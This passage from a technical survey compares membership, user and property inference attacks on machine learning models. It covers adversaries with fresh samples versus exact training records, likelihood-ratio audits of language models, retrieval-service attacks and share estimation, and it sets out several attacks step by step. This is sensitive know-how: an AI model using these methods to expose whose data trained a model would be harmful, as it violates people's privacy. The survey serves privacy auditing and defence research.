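In all five experiments, the strong adversary received twice as many records per attempt as the weak one. A larger batch gives a steadier score, so some of each gap may come from the number of records rather than from their use in training. Abascal and colleagues held out eight photographs of each celebrity and 16 posts by each Stack Overflow user but gave the weak adversary only four in either case, so they could have given it more. They could also have given the strong adversary fewer. The preprint reports no comparison with equal batches on real data, and the summary of the conference version mentions none.

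Batch size is unlikely to explain the large gaps, based on a rough calculation that is not in the paper. If the embeddings are normally distributed and all the noise in the variance score comes from the choice of records, going from four records to eight reduces the noise by a factor of √(7/3), or about 1.5. On CelebA people, that would raise the weak adversary's AUC from 0.55 to about 0.58, still far below the strong adversary's 0.92. For the inner product attack on Stack Overflow users, four records make 6 pairs and eight make 28. Even if every pair were independent evidence, the weak adversary's AUC would rise from 0.62 to about 0.75, compared with 0.999 for the strong adversary.

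The allowance matters more where the gap is small. On FEMNIST, the same allowance raises the weak adversary's variance AUC from 0.57 to 0.61, more than a quarter of the way to the strong adversary's 0.69. On Stack Overflow topics, the strong adversary's lead is less than 0.01, which the allowance would more than cancel. The topic experiment is good evidence that fresh posts are enough for a successful attack, but it doesn't establish that training posts work any better.

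### Varying the amount of data

Abascal and colleagues also ran the variance attack on small networks with synthetic data. They mention eight records per task and don't give separate numbers for the two adversaries, so this is the closest they come to an equal comparison of the adversaries on neural networks. They generated the records as in the model of averages. Each task's labelling rule projects a record into a space shared by all tasks, then labels it by which side of that task's boundary it falls on. A network can therefore learn the projection from all the tasks together, but needs a separate output layer for each.

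The strong adversary still had the advantage when data were scarce. Its AUC fell sharply as the number of records per task or the number of tasks grew, and the gap between the strong and weak adversaries narrowed. Embedding size made little difference to either adversary.

The model of averages predicts a decline as the number of tasks grows, but hardly any when only the number of records per task grows. With *s*² = *v*² and eight records per attempt, increasing the training records per task from 20 to 160 lowers the strong adversary's signal-to-noise ratio by just 2%. The fall is probably sharper in networks because they can memorise individual records when they have few of them, while an average gives every record the same small weight however few there are.

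### Two kinds of generalisation gap

Researchers often link membership inference to the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new records and its loss on training records. When each person is a task, new records may come from people in the training set or from people outside it, and the success of the strong and weak adversaries depends on different comparisons.

To study this, Abascal and colleagues trained eight models on different random sets of 128 Stack Overflow users and ran the inner product attack at various stages of training. A stranger has no output layer, so they averaged the predictions of 16 randomly chosen users' layers to get a loss for strangers. They then compared each adversary's AUC with a different gap:

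- **Strong adversary:** the loss on strangers' posts minus the loss on training posts. The AUC rose steeply while this gap was still small.
- **Weak adversary:** the loss on strangers' posts minus the loss on fresh posts by users in the training set. The AUC rose with this gap too, but less regularly.

The second gap measures how much better the model performs on posts by people in its training data, including posts it was not trained on. Abascal and colleagues conclude that the model memorises some information about a user as a whole, as well as about particular posts. A developer who compares only training posts with fresh posts by the same users could find no difference even though the model is vulnerable to the weak adversary.

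In a further experiment with topics as tasks, the weak adversary's AUC again rose with the second gap, and both reached much higher values than with users as tasks. We would expect this if the weak adversary exploits something the model needs for its task.

In these results, leakage and the loss gaps grow together during training, but this doesn't show that one causes the other, because more rounds of training could increase both. The gaps also include the benefit of a personal output layer, which strangers lack and the attacker never sees, so some of the difference in loss may come from the output layers rather than the shared network.

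### Defences

Abascal and colleagues suggest user-level differential privacy as a defence but do not test it. It limits how much the trained model can depend on all of one user's data, so it covers fresh samples as well as training records. They found only one earlier work with algorithms that give this guarantee for multitask learning across separate participants. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning*, a systematic study of differentially private personalisation, classifies the forms such guarantees can take. The underlying problem is that the output of one person's model can depend on other people's data.

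Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, has weakened membership inference in some earlier work even without the added noise that differential privacy requires. Abascal and colleagues' attacks still succeeded on networks trained with clipping. They did not train the same networks without it, so it is unclear whether clipping reduced the leakage.

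## Detecting a person's or publisher's participation from fresh samples

The attacks on shared networks use embeddings, which many services don't release. A language model's predictions about a text are easier for outsiders to use, and an author or a newspaper could use them to find out whether a company trained on their writing. Early tests of this kind assumed that whoever ran the test had the exact texts the company used.

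### From exact records to fresh samples

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, built a test for people who want to know whether a model trained on their messages or comments. They tried it on three small text generators, which predicted the next word of Reddit comments, translated TED talks and replied to lines of film dialogue. The test has four steps:

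1. The auditor trains ten shadow models on other people's texts.
2. For each person, the auditor sends texts to a shadow model and notes how highly it ranks each correct next word.
3. The auditor trains a classifier to tell, from the distribution of these ranks, whose texts the shadow model trained on.
4. The auditor collects the same ranks from the target model and applies the classifier.

Most of the signal came from rare words. The models ranked common words similarly in training sentences and new ones, but ranked a rare word much higher in a sentence from the training set. With 300 people in the training set, the auditor made no mistakes. The AUC was around 0.9 with 4,000 people and lower with 10,000.

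Song and Shmatikov also mixed texts that were not used in training into the auditor's queries. The classifier then missed more participants, and on the translation model it missed nearly all of them once half the texts were unused. The AUC stayed high, so the scores still separated participants from others. The threshold was wrong because the classifier had learned it from exact training texts, so an attacker with fresh samples has to set it using fresh samples.

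Other researchers then dropped the requirement for exact records. *The Audio Auditor* (Miao, Xue and colleagues, 2021) did so for speech recognition, and *FACE-AUDITOR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did so for face recognition. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) studied a related question in federated learning, where many participants train one model without pooling their data and several of them may hold records from the same person.

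Li, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning*, measured how much having exact training records helps an attacker. They attacked a network that recognises the same pedestrian in different camera images. Training pulls each person's images together in the embedding space, so the attacker measures how tightly a batch of images clusters. They raised the share of training images in the attacker's batch from none to all.

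Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 91.7% on the Market-1501 images, but only from 74.3% to 78.1% on PRID-2011. The published precision and recall imply that the FPR stayed the same, at about 16% on Market-1501 and 37% on PRID-2011. All of the improvement came from the TPR, which rose from 50% to 100% on Market-1501 and from 86% to 93% on PRID-2011. In the task game, too, the two adversaries have the same FPR and differ only in TPR when they use equal batches and the same threshold.

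The smaller gap on PRID-2011 fits the model of averages, in which the gap between the adversaries shrinks as the number of records per person grows. Everyone in PRID-2011 had at least 66 training images, while some people in Market-1501 had only eight. But the PRID-2011 images are frames from video, and neighbouring frames can look almost identical. Some of the "fresh" images may have been near copies of training images, which could also explain the smaller gap.

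### A likelihood ratio for language models

Most of these attacks need shadow models, which are too expensive to train when the target is a large language model. Kandpal and colleagues replaced them with a single reference model that has not trained on the person's data. The attacker has *m* fresh texts, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, and computes

*T* = (1/*m*) × the sum, over all *m* texts, of log(*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *r*(*x*ᵢ)).

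Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the target model gives to a text, and *r*(*x*) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The attacker concludes that the person took part if *T* exceeds a threshold. Without the reference model, a message full of common phrases would score high whoever wrote it. The natural reference is the target model before fine-tuning. On emails, using this reference gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for unrelated models of similar size.

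The likelihood ratio is the most powerful test of which of two given distributions a set of texts came from. This optimality result does not carry over to the attacker's question, which is whether Anna's writing was in the training data, because neither model wrote her emails. Kandpal and colleagues use the ratio as a substitute that is practical to compute.

To see which people are at risk, they analyse an ideal case in which the target model has learned the mixture of all users' texts perfectly and the reference model has learned the same mixture without Anna. Let *α* be Anna's share of the data, *A* the distribution of her texts and *R* the distribution of everybody else's. As the number of fresh texts grows, *T* approaches an expected value *T̄*, which satisfies

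log *α* + KL(*A*‖*R*) < *T̄* ≤ *α* · χ²(*A*‖*R*).

KL and χ² both measure how unusual Anna's texts are. KL is the average of log(*A*(*x*)/*R*(*x*)) over her texts, and χ² is the average of *A*(*x*)/*R*(*x*), minus one. To prove the bounds, we start with the probability the target model gives a text, which is *αA*(*x*) + (1 − *α*)*R*(*x*). The score is therefore log([*αA*(*x*) + (1 − *α*)*R*(*x*)]/*R*(*x*)). Dropping the term (1 − *α*)*R*(*x*) gives the lower bound, and the upper bound follows because log(1 + *t*) ≤ *t*.

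Suppose Anna wrote 1% of the texts, and hers differ from other people's only in a closing phrase, which ends all of hers and one in 1,000 of theirs. The phrase is then 11 times as likely under the target model as under the reference model, so *T̄* is 2.4, between bounds of 2.3 and 10.0. If she had written only 0.1% of the texts, *T̄* would be 0.7. If she had written 1% but half of other people's texts ended with the phrase, *T̄* would be 0.01, and the lower bound would be negative and therefore useless.

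Kandpal and colleagues conclude that large contributors and unusual ones are easiest to detect, and that nobody can reliably detect a person who is neither. The second conclusion is less secure because the bounds concern only the average score, not how much it varies.

The ideal model depends on the distribution of Anna's texts but not on which texts she contributed, so her training texts and fresh texts would have the same expected score. The analysis describes the signal available to both the strong and the weak adversary. It leaves out memorisation of individual texts, which helps only the strong adversary.

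### Comments, news articles and emails

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model with 125 million parameters, on three collections, using half of the sources in each. For every source, they kept a tenth of the texts out of training and gave these to the attacker.

| | Reddit comments | CC News articles | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Account | Web domain | Sender's address |
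| Number of sources | 5,194 | 2,839 | 136 |
| Median texts per source | 144 | 87 | 279 |
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 1.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 7.1% | 11.0% | 27.9% |

The order agrees with the analysis. An average Enron employee supplied about 1.5% of the training emails, while an average Reddit account supplied about 0.04% of the comments. Emails also contain names, addresses and signatures. The Enron TPR of 4.4% at an FPR of 1% is very coarse, because it represents three people, and with 68 absent employees even one false alarm would exceed an FPR of 1%.

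One fresh text was often enough to do better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.73 for an email and 0.62 for a news article. Using fifty articles raised the AUC for news only to 0.68.

On CC News, a model with 1.3 billion parameters was no more vulnerable than one a tenth its size (AUC 0.65 and 0.66), although larger models are usually more vulnerable to ordinary membership inference. The larger model predicted all publishers' articles better, but the gap between participating and absent publishers was about the same as for the small model. The AUC rose during training as this gap widened, and it is the second generalisation gap that Abascal and colleagues measured on Stack Overflow. Stopping training early would have helped little, because on CC News the attack reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the training.

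GPT-Neo's original training data probably included some of the same texts, from both participating and non-participating sources. Kandpal and colleagues argue that this overlap can only make the attack look weaker, because the reference model already predicts those texts well.

Their preprint reports no test with exact training texts, so it does not measure how much a strong adversary would gain. For generated text, the closest comparison is Abascal and colleagues' experiment with Reddit users, in which training posts gave a higher AUC than fresh ones but almost the same TPR at 1% FPR.

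### Shared phrases and repeated articles

Averages over real users may not show that a few face a greater risk. Kandpal and colleagues therefore made 180 artificial users, or canaries, each by copying a short passage from one of a real user's texts into all of that user's other texts. On CC News, a passage of five tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.69. On Reddit, ten tokens raised it from 0.56 to 0.65. A real user's email signature or favourite phrase could have the same effect.

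The canaries were much harder to detect when they contributed less data. On CC News, with a ten-token passage, the AUC fell from 0.77 for canaries with 100 training articles to almost 0.5 for those with five. A developer can limit each person's contribution only if there are enough people to make up for the lost data. Training with differential privacy for individual texts also lowered the AUC on emails, but it protects single texts rather than people and was only a partial defence.

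When passages are repeated, the attacker's fresh texts can also contain passages from the training data. About 11% of the CC News articles were exact repeats of another article from the same domain, and many of these repeats were not really articles. One consumer website had about 3,000 copies of the same notice about care homes. When Kandpal and colleagues removed the repeats, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.59 and the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 4.3% to 1.8%.

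They interpret this as evidence that repetition increases the risk to a source. It may also reflect how they chose the attacker's texts. Setting aside a tenth of a domain's articles at random leaves copies of some of them in the training set. An attacker who holds such an article is a strong adversary, even if unaware of it. The figure of 0.59 is the better estimate of what an attacker can learn from fresh articles.

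### Turning scores into a decision

An attacker who has computed *T* for a newspaper still has to decide how high is high enough. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, answer this with control sources, which are sources known to have contributed nothing to the model update in question. A platform might use accounts that people opened after the update. The method divides the controls into a reference group and a calibration group, then proceeds as follows:

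1. **Document score.** For each document, the auditor computes how much the update raised its log-probability, divided by its number of tokens.
2. **Reference-tail frequency.** The auditor finds the share of reference documents that score at least as high, giving every reference source equal weight. A slight adjustment keeps this share above zero.
3. **Cap.** The auditor replaces any frequency below 0.05 with 0.05 and takes the negative natural logarithm. No document can then contribute more than about 3.0.
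4. **Average.** The auditor averages these contributions over the source's documents.
5. **Rank.** The auditor counts the calibration sources whose average is at least as high as the target's, adds one, and divides by the number of calibration sources plus one. The result is a p-value, and the auditor declares participation if it is at or below a chosen level.

The cap limits how much a single unusual document can raise a source's score. Suppose that one source has two documents, each with a frequency of 0.15, and another has two with frequencies of 0.01 and 1. Without a cap, the first source scores −log 0.15 = 1.90, and the second scores (4.61 + 0)/2 = 2.30 and looks more suspicious. With the cap, 0.01 becomes 0.05, the second source's score drops to (3.00 + 0)/2 = 1.50, and the first source, with its two moderately unusual documents, ranks higher.

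The p-value guarantees that the probability of a false accusation is at most the chosen level if the target took no part and is exchangeable with the calibration sources, meaning that it was equally likely to land at any place in the ranking. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scores are, but it can fail when the calibration sources differ from the target in period or subject.

The number of calibration sources limits how strong the evidence can be. Liu, Zou and Zhu used 59 in three of their collections and 25 for Enron, which has few employees. Even a target that outscores every calibration source gets a p-value of 1/60 (1.7%) in those three collections and 1/26 (3.8%) for Enron, so neither test can detect participation at the 1% level. That level requires at least 99 calibration sources, and the 0.1% level requires at least 999.

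They again fine-tuned the small GPT-Neo model and gave the auditor at most 16 documents per source, excluding exact copies of training texts. The fourth collection consists of comments by Chromium browser developers. The table compares their method with a plain average of the same document scores.

| | Reddit | CC News | Enron | Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, plain average | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
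| AUC, capped method | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| TPR at the 5% level, plain average | 9.5% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| TPR at the 5% level, capped method | 8.8% | 14.1% | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| TPR at the 10% level, plain average | 17.7% | 20.9% | 41.6% | 17.9% |
| TPR at the 10% level, capped method | 17.2% | 24.1% | 32.9% | 21.8% |

The capped method had the higher AUC on every collection, though never by more than 2.5 percentage points. Fresh documents contain a modest signal here, even when they are combined in a better way. At the 5% level, the auditor missed more than 85% of the participating sources in all four collections.

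On Enron, the plain average did better than the capped method at the 10% level, probably in part because its calibration group was larger. It needs no reference group, so it used all 50 controls for ranking, while the capped method used 25. With 50 controls, a target passes at the 10% level if at most four of them match or beat it, which gives a false positive rate of 9.8%. With 25, at most one may do so, a stricter threshold with a rate of 7.7%.

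Liu, Zou and Zhu repeated the comparison 500 times with different controls, but used the same trained model for each collection every time. The results therefore don't show how much the signal would vary if a developer trained the model again.

In a further test, the researchers trained only on documents written before a certain date and queried only with later ones, as an outsider with only recent samples would. At the 10% level, the auditor detected 17.7% of the Reddit accounts, 19.9% of the news sites and 22.8% of the Enron employees, with false positive rates close to 10% or lower. The auditor therefore does not need documents from the same period as the training data to detect participation.

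### Attackers who hold a near copy

Some samples fall between training records and fresh data, such as paraphrases, edited photographs and records with missing entries. Song and Shmatikov tested an early case by machine-translating people's Reddit comments into Japanese and back before sending them to the model. The translated comments were often barely readable, yet the AUC was 0.86 with Google's translator and 0.78 with Yandex's, compared with 1 for the original comments. But their classifier found only 17% and 1% of the participants, respectively, because it had again learned its threshold from exact texts.

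Ordinary membership attacks can fail on much smaller changes. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, flipped images from left to right, and the AUC of an attack on an image classifier fell by about 20%. This is correct behaviour by the usual definition, since a flipped photograph is not the training record. They argue that this definition is too narrow for measuring privacy, because a similar record, such as a photograph of the same person from another angle, can reveal the same private information.

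In their version of the membership game, the attacker receives a range of possible records and must say whether any of them was in the training data. The range might contain every way of filling the gaps in a customer's purchase history, every sentence within eight word substitutions of a given one, or every photograph of one person. In the last case, the game becomes user inference.

The attacker draws samples from the range, runs an ordinary membership attack on each, discards some of the scores and averages the rest. For real photographs, the attacker discards the lowest scores, which carry little signal, and for artificial samples the highest, because membership attacks often produce false positives on unnatural inputs.

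Tao and Shokri compared this with scoring only the record at the centre of the range. The AUC rose by 1 to 4 percentage points on purchase histories, transformed images and edited sentences, depending on the underlying attack. It rose by 4 to 5 points on photographs of celebrities, but part of that gain must come from using up to 18 fresh photographs instead of one. Using the same documents for both methods, Liu, Zou and Zhu found that dropping the lowest quarter of the scores was slightly better than a plain average on two collections and worse on the other two.

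A range helps only if the attacker's samples come close to what the model trained on. Tao and Shokri's attack on celebrities improved steadily as they raised the share of training photographs in the sample from none to half. In other tests, widening the range without adding training records made the attack worse.

A near copy of a record can be more useful to an attacker when a service looks records up instead of training on them. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies a service with a private store of texts, each with a question and its answer. When a user submits a text and a question, the service adds the most similar stored example to the language model's prompt. The attacker wants to know whether a certain text is in the store. A paraphrase of that text will often retrieve the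 original, because the search compares meaning rather than wording.

They compared three earlier attacks with two of their own, which come last in this list:

- **Answer score:** The attacker submits the whole text and reads the score the model gives to the correct answer. Many services do not reveal this.
- **Continuation:** The attacker submits the first tenth of the text, asks for the rest and compares the reply with the attacker's copy.
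- **Wrong answer:** The attacker puts more and more copies of the text and question, each with the same wrong answer, into the query and counts the rounds until the model gives that answer too.
- **Reference model:** The attacker asks for the next word after many different openings of the text, and uses a second model to estimate how probable the true words were.
- **Answers only:** The attacker asks the question with longer and longer openings of the text. A correct answer after only a few words suggests that the service retrieved the rest from its store.

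The table gives results for one language model, Pythia-1.4B, on a mixed collection of encyclopaedia, news, Reddit and shopping texts.

| Attack | AUC, exact text | AUC, paraphrase | TPR at 1% FPR, exact text | TPR at 1% FPR, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score | 0.99 | 0.62 | 68% | 11% |
| Continuation | 0.86 | 0.62 | 66% | 17% |
| Wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2% | 1% |
| Reference model | 0.88 | 0.88 | 14% | 18% |
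| Answers only | 0.87 | 0.71 | 9% | 11% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that their attacks withstand paraphrasing better, and the reference-model attack clearly does when measured by AUC. But at an FPR of 1%, the highest true-positive rate among the attacks falls from 68% with the exact text to 18% with a paraphrase, so having the exact wording still helps an attacker greatly in making confident identifications. The loss also varies with the material, and on longer news articles the answer-score attack kept an AUC of 0.86 under paraphrase.

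These figures do not apply to models that have only trained on a record. In the retrieval service, a good paraphrase causes the system to retrieve the original text and give it to the model, whereas an attacker on a trained model must rely on whatever the weights retained.

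## Property inference with population samples or training records

Property inference attacks try to learn about the make-up of the whole training set rather than about a single contributor. A company might want to know what proportion of a competitor's customers are women, and a hospital might not want outsiders to learn how many of its patients have HIV. Researchers almost always give the attacker only data from outside the training set, because a small random sample of the training records would be enough to estimate the proportion without attacking the model.

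### The game and the usual attack

In Suri and Evans' version of the game, the attacker has two candidate shares in mind, *t*₀ and *t*₁, perhaps 50% and 20% women:

1. The challenger flips a coin to choose one of the two shares.
2. The challenger draws a training set with that share from a population that the attacker also knows, and trains a model on it.
3. The attacker receives access to the model and guesses which share the challenger chose.

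An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. Suri and Evans define the share over the distribution the training set is drawn from, while Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022), in *SNAP*, define it over the training set itself. In a training set of 6,500 records, the two shares typically differ by about half a percentage point, so the choice of definition rarely matters.

The usual attack has five steps:

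1. The attacker collects records from the population, none of them from the target's training set.
2. By leaving some records out, the attacker builds many datasets with share *t*₀ and many with share *t*₁.
3. The attacker trains a shadow model on each dataset.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise the share from a shadow model's weights, or from its outputs on a fixed set of queries.
5. The attacker applies the classifier to the target model.

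The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so an attacker who uses the weights needs a classifier whose output doesn't depend on that order. Suri and Evans trained 800 shadow models for each share to fit such a classifier.

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the classifier with a vote. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each share and sends the same queries to all of them and to the target. For each pair of shadow models, one from each share, the attacker checks which model's predicted probabilities are closer to the target's and counts a vote for that model's share. This attack uses only the target's outputs, yet it usually did better than the classifier that uses weights. In distinguishing 50% women from 20%, it was right 90% of the time on census records and 89% on hospital records, compared with 79% and 50% for the classifier.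 It did worse than the classifier on two of the four attributes tested on celebrity photographs.

Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, identify three reasons why a model reveals such a share. First, the relation between inputs and labels may differ between groups, so a model fitted mostly to women learns something different from one fitted mostly to men. Second, the model may have the wrong form for the data. If a developer fits a straight line to a curve, the slope depends on where most of the records lie. Third, the training set is finite, so predictions are less reliable for a group with few records. Hartmann and colleagues showed on synthetic data that an attacker can exploit each of these.

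Property inference does not require the model to memorise individual records. On celebrity photographs, Suri and colleagues found that the attack was already effective after a single pass over the training data and became less effective once the model started to overfit. Membership inference, by contrast, becomes more effective when the model overfits.

### Why the attacker may not have a random sample

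Suri and Evans keep the attacker's records separate from the developer's, and point out that an attacker with the training data could find the share of records with the property by inspecting the data. Other researchers do the same. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) run membership inference both with outside data and with part of the real training set, but property inference only with outside data.

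Even a small random sample of the training records would be enough to estimate a property such as the share of women. If half of the training records are women's, the share of women in a random sample of *m* records has a standard error of √(0.25/*m*). With 100 records this is 5 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples are within 10 points of the true share. An adversary with 100 records could also distinguish a share of 50% from one of 20% more than 99% of the time, and would never need to query the model.

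A hundred fresh draws from the distribution that the developer sampled would work almost as well as a hundred training records. For a training set of 6,500 records, half of them women's, the standard error is 4.96 percentage points with training records and 5.04 with fresh ones. The wide gap between the strong and weak adversaries on photographs of people nearly disappears here, because counting does not depend on whether a model has processed the records.

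The attacker in property inference must therefore have no random sample of training or fresh records that reflects the developer's mix. It may have many women's and men's records from the population, but it must not know in what proportion the developer combined them. When Suri and Evans give both parties data from the same distribution, they mean the population from which they derive both candidate mixes. In this respect the attacker is weaker than the weak adversary in the task game, who has fresh samples from the source it wants to detect.

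Suri and Evans measure leakage as the number of records someone would have to draw from the training distribution to do as well as the attack. For an attacker who estimates a share *α* with mean squared error *ω*, this number is *α*(1 − *α*)/*ω*. Their attack on a model trained on X-rays of hands had a squared error of about 0.001, equivalent to drawing about 270 records. On census records and celebrity photographs, the attacks were equivalent to drawing between 5 and 11 records.

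Suri and Evans use a different formula for attackers who only choose between two shares. Its results are misleadingly low because it relies on a loose upper bound on what a sampler could achieve. For the attack with 90% accuracy on census records, it gives an equivalent sample of 2.1 records. Suri and Evans conclude from such figures that most attacks are less accurate than the best test on two records. By direct calculation, however, that test distinguishes a 50% share from a 20% share only about 70% of the time, and matching the census attack takes 16 records. A modest random leak of records would still be more informative than most of these attacks.

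The threat model can include training records without making the game trivial if the records are a biased sample, such as a leak from a single clinic or branch. If women's records are twice as likely to leak as men's, a training set with 50% women produces a leak with about 67%, and a larger leak does not bring that figure closer to 50%. The attacker could correct for the bias only if it knew the size of the bias.

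Suri and colleagues tested an attack on a developer who had tried to hide the original shares of women and men by discarding records from the larger group until the two were equal. The attacker had equal numbers of women's and men's training records, so it could not infer the original shares from those counts alone. It ran a membership attack on every record it held to see whether the developer had discarded more women's records or more men's. The table compares how often this attacker was right with the results of two attackers who had no training records.

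| Attacker | Census | Hand X-rays | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no training records | 56.7% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Known training records, equal numbers per group | 57.1% | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| No training records, but shadow models with the same balancing | 80.4% | 50.0% | 64.7% |

The known records helped noticeably only on the X-rays, where they made up a large part of the training set. On the other two datasets, the attacker gained more by copying the developer's procedure than by having some of the developer's data.

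### How much the attacker needs to know

Some earlier experiments let the attacker's data overlap with the developer's. Ganju and colleagues reported 97% accuracy in telling whether a model was trained on census records with 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced this result, then separated the two parties' records and matched the training sets in size and label proportions. Accuracy fell to 62%. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the overlap.

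Their test on graphs of network traffic shows the effect of overlap more clearly. The attack was almost perfect when both parties drew from the same pool, but without overlap the best attack was right only 63% of the time. A shadow model and a target trained on some of the same records may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the attribute. High accuracy on overlapping data is therefore poor evidence that an outsider could infer the share.

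Suri and colleagues kept the adversary's data separate from the victim's and removed other kinds of knowledge from the adversary. In the table below, accuracy is averaged over comparisons of a 50% share with ten other shares, from 0% to 100%, and the attribute is always sex.

| Change for the attacker | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models differ from the target in complexity | Census | 86.9% | 72.7% |
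| Shadow models use a ready-made image network, target trained from scratch | Celebrity photographs | 85.3% | 71.0% |
| Target returns labels instead of probabilities | Celebrity photographs | 85.3% | 77.8% |
| Target returns labels instead of probabilities | Census | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| 5 shadow models per share instead of 50 | Census | 82.5% | 73.0% |

The type of shadow model mattered most. Against a small neural network trained on census records, an attacker was right about 82% of the time with neural shadow models and about 57% with linear ones. The attacker did not need to match the exact architecture, since two-layer and three-layer networks worked equally well against each other.

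The attackers in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* had between a quarter and a half as many records as the developer, from the same collection. Suri and colleagues call this a strong assumption that is often unlikely to hold. They leave the effect of having less data to future work, and neither paper measures the effect of data from a different population. We therefore know more about how well these attacks work against an unfamiliar model than about how well they work with limited or mismatched data.

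Record-level differential privacy is not designed to stop property inference, because it limits each record's influence on the model but does not hide what the records have in common. Training with ε = 1 reduced the attack's accuracy on census records from 82.5% to 69.3%. But when the attacker trained its shadow models with the same privacy setting, accuracy rose to 86.4%, so most of the apparent protection came from the mismatch between the shadow models and the target.

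### Whether an attribute is present at all

When *t*₀ is 0, the attacker wants to know whether the training set contains any records with the attribute. Chaudhari and colleagues call this *property existence*. Randomly leaked training records are much less useful for this purpose. If 0.1% of the training records have the attribute, a random sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including one, and it takes about 3,000 records to raise the chance to 95%. The attacker can do better by observing how the model responds to fresh records that have the attribute.

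Detecting that a group is absent from the training data can be easier than determining its precise share. On census records, Suri and Evans' attack was almost always right when one of the two candidate training sets contained no women, whatever the share of women in the other. On celebrity photographs, it was far from perfect even in that case. Suri and Evans suggest that the results differ because the census model receives sex as an input, whereas an image network has to infer it from the photograph.

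Chaudhari and colleagues consider an attacker who can also add records to the training set, as a participant in a collaborative project might. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes outside records with the attribute, such as women who work in sales, and finds which label is rarer among them.
2. The attacker gives that label to records which should have the common one, and plants them in the training data.
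3. For each candidate share, the attacker trains a few shadow models, four at most, on outside data with the same planted records.
4. The attacker measures how confidently these models label records with the attribute, fits a normal distribution to the results for each share, and sets a threshold between the two.
5. The attacker queries the target with such records and compares its confidence with the threshold.

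The planted records strongly influence how the model labels saleswomen if the training set has no genuine records of them, but many genuine records would outweigh the planted ones. In tests of property existence, eight or fewer planted records were enough for over 95% accuracy. In the ordinary game, an attacker who controlled 0.4% of the census training data could distinguish a share of 1% from one of 3.5% with 96% accuracy.

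This attacker chose some of the training records itself, so it cannot learn anything about the rest by counting them. Those records help the attack because they change the model.

If the attribute is "belongs to Anna", property existence becomes user inference. Hartmann and colleagues call this case *distributional membership inference*, in which the two candidate training sets differ only in whether they include one party's data.

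Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a database that records cancer patients' weight and blood pressure on several days. A patient's acquaintance would not know the exact readings but could estimate their likely range from the patient's appearance and fitness. The definition makes explicit that if another patient's readings follow the same distribution, a weak adversary may detect that distribution without knowing which of the two people took part. Exact records could help the attacker tell them apart.

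These attackers differ from the weak adversary on shared networks mainly in how much data they need. Abascal and colleagues study task inference, which comes close to property existence when the tasks are topics. They note that Chaudhari's and Hartmann's attackers need enough records of the target group to train shadow models, while their own attacker needs only a batch of such records.

As a defence, Hartmann and colleagues propose training models to rely only on relations that hold for every party. A relation specific to one party then influences the model less, which in some cases protects that party without reducing the model's accuracy.

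### Estimating shares from language models

A language model can generate text, which gives the attacker a way to estimate a share without any outside data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned three open models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, of which 30%, 50% or 70% concerned female patients. They tried to recover this share with two attacks:

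- **Generation:** The attacker prompts the model with an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects 2,000 continuations for each of three prompts, and has another language model label the patient's sex. The share of women in the generated texts is the estimate.
- **Word frequency:** The attacker trains 35 or more shadow models on outside conversations with shares from 20% to 80%. It finds words whose frequency in the generated texts tracks the share, such as "her" and "his", and fits a model that predicts the share from these frequencies.

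For the word-frequency attack, Huang and colleagues set aside 14,791 conversations that no target model trained on. For each sex, these were the same kinds of conversation as in the training data, but the proportion of the sexes was different. They explain that the problem would be trivial if the attacker's data had the same distribution as the training data.

They also fine-tuned the models in two ways. In chat-completion mode, the model learns to predict the whole conversation, and in question-answering mode, it learns to predict only the doctor's reply. The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three shares. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points.

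| Model | Chat completion, generation | Chat completion, word frequency | Question answering, generation | Question answering, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

A random sample of 100 training conversations would have an average error of about 3.8 points. In chat-completion mode, the generation attack matched this error for Pythia and had a lower error for both Llama models, although the attacker had no records. These models generate conversations in roughly the proportions of their training data, so the attacker can use them to produce the kind of random sample that the attacker isn't given under the rules of the game.

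In question-answering mode, the generation attack was worse than always guessing 50%. A patient's sex usually appears in the patient's own message, which the model does not learn to predict in this mode, so the patients it generates still reflect its earlier training. The word-frequency attack did better, but the attacker had to know the original model. When the attacker trained shadow models from Llama-3 to attack a fine-tuned Llama-1, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to 20 at shares of both 30% and 70%, which is no better than guessing 50%. In chat-completion mode, the mismatch made little difference.

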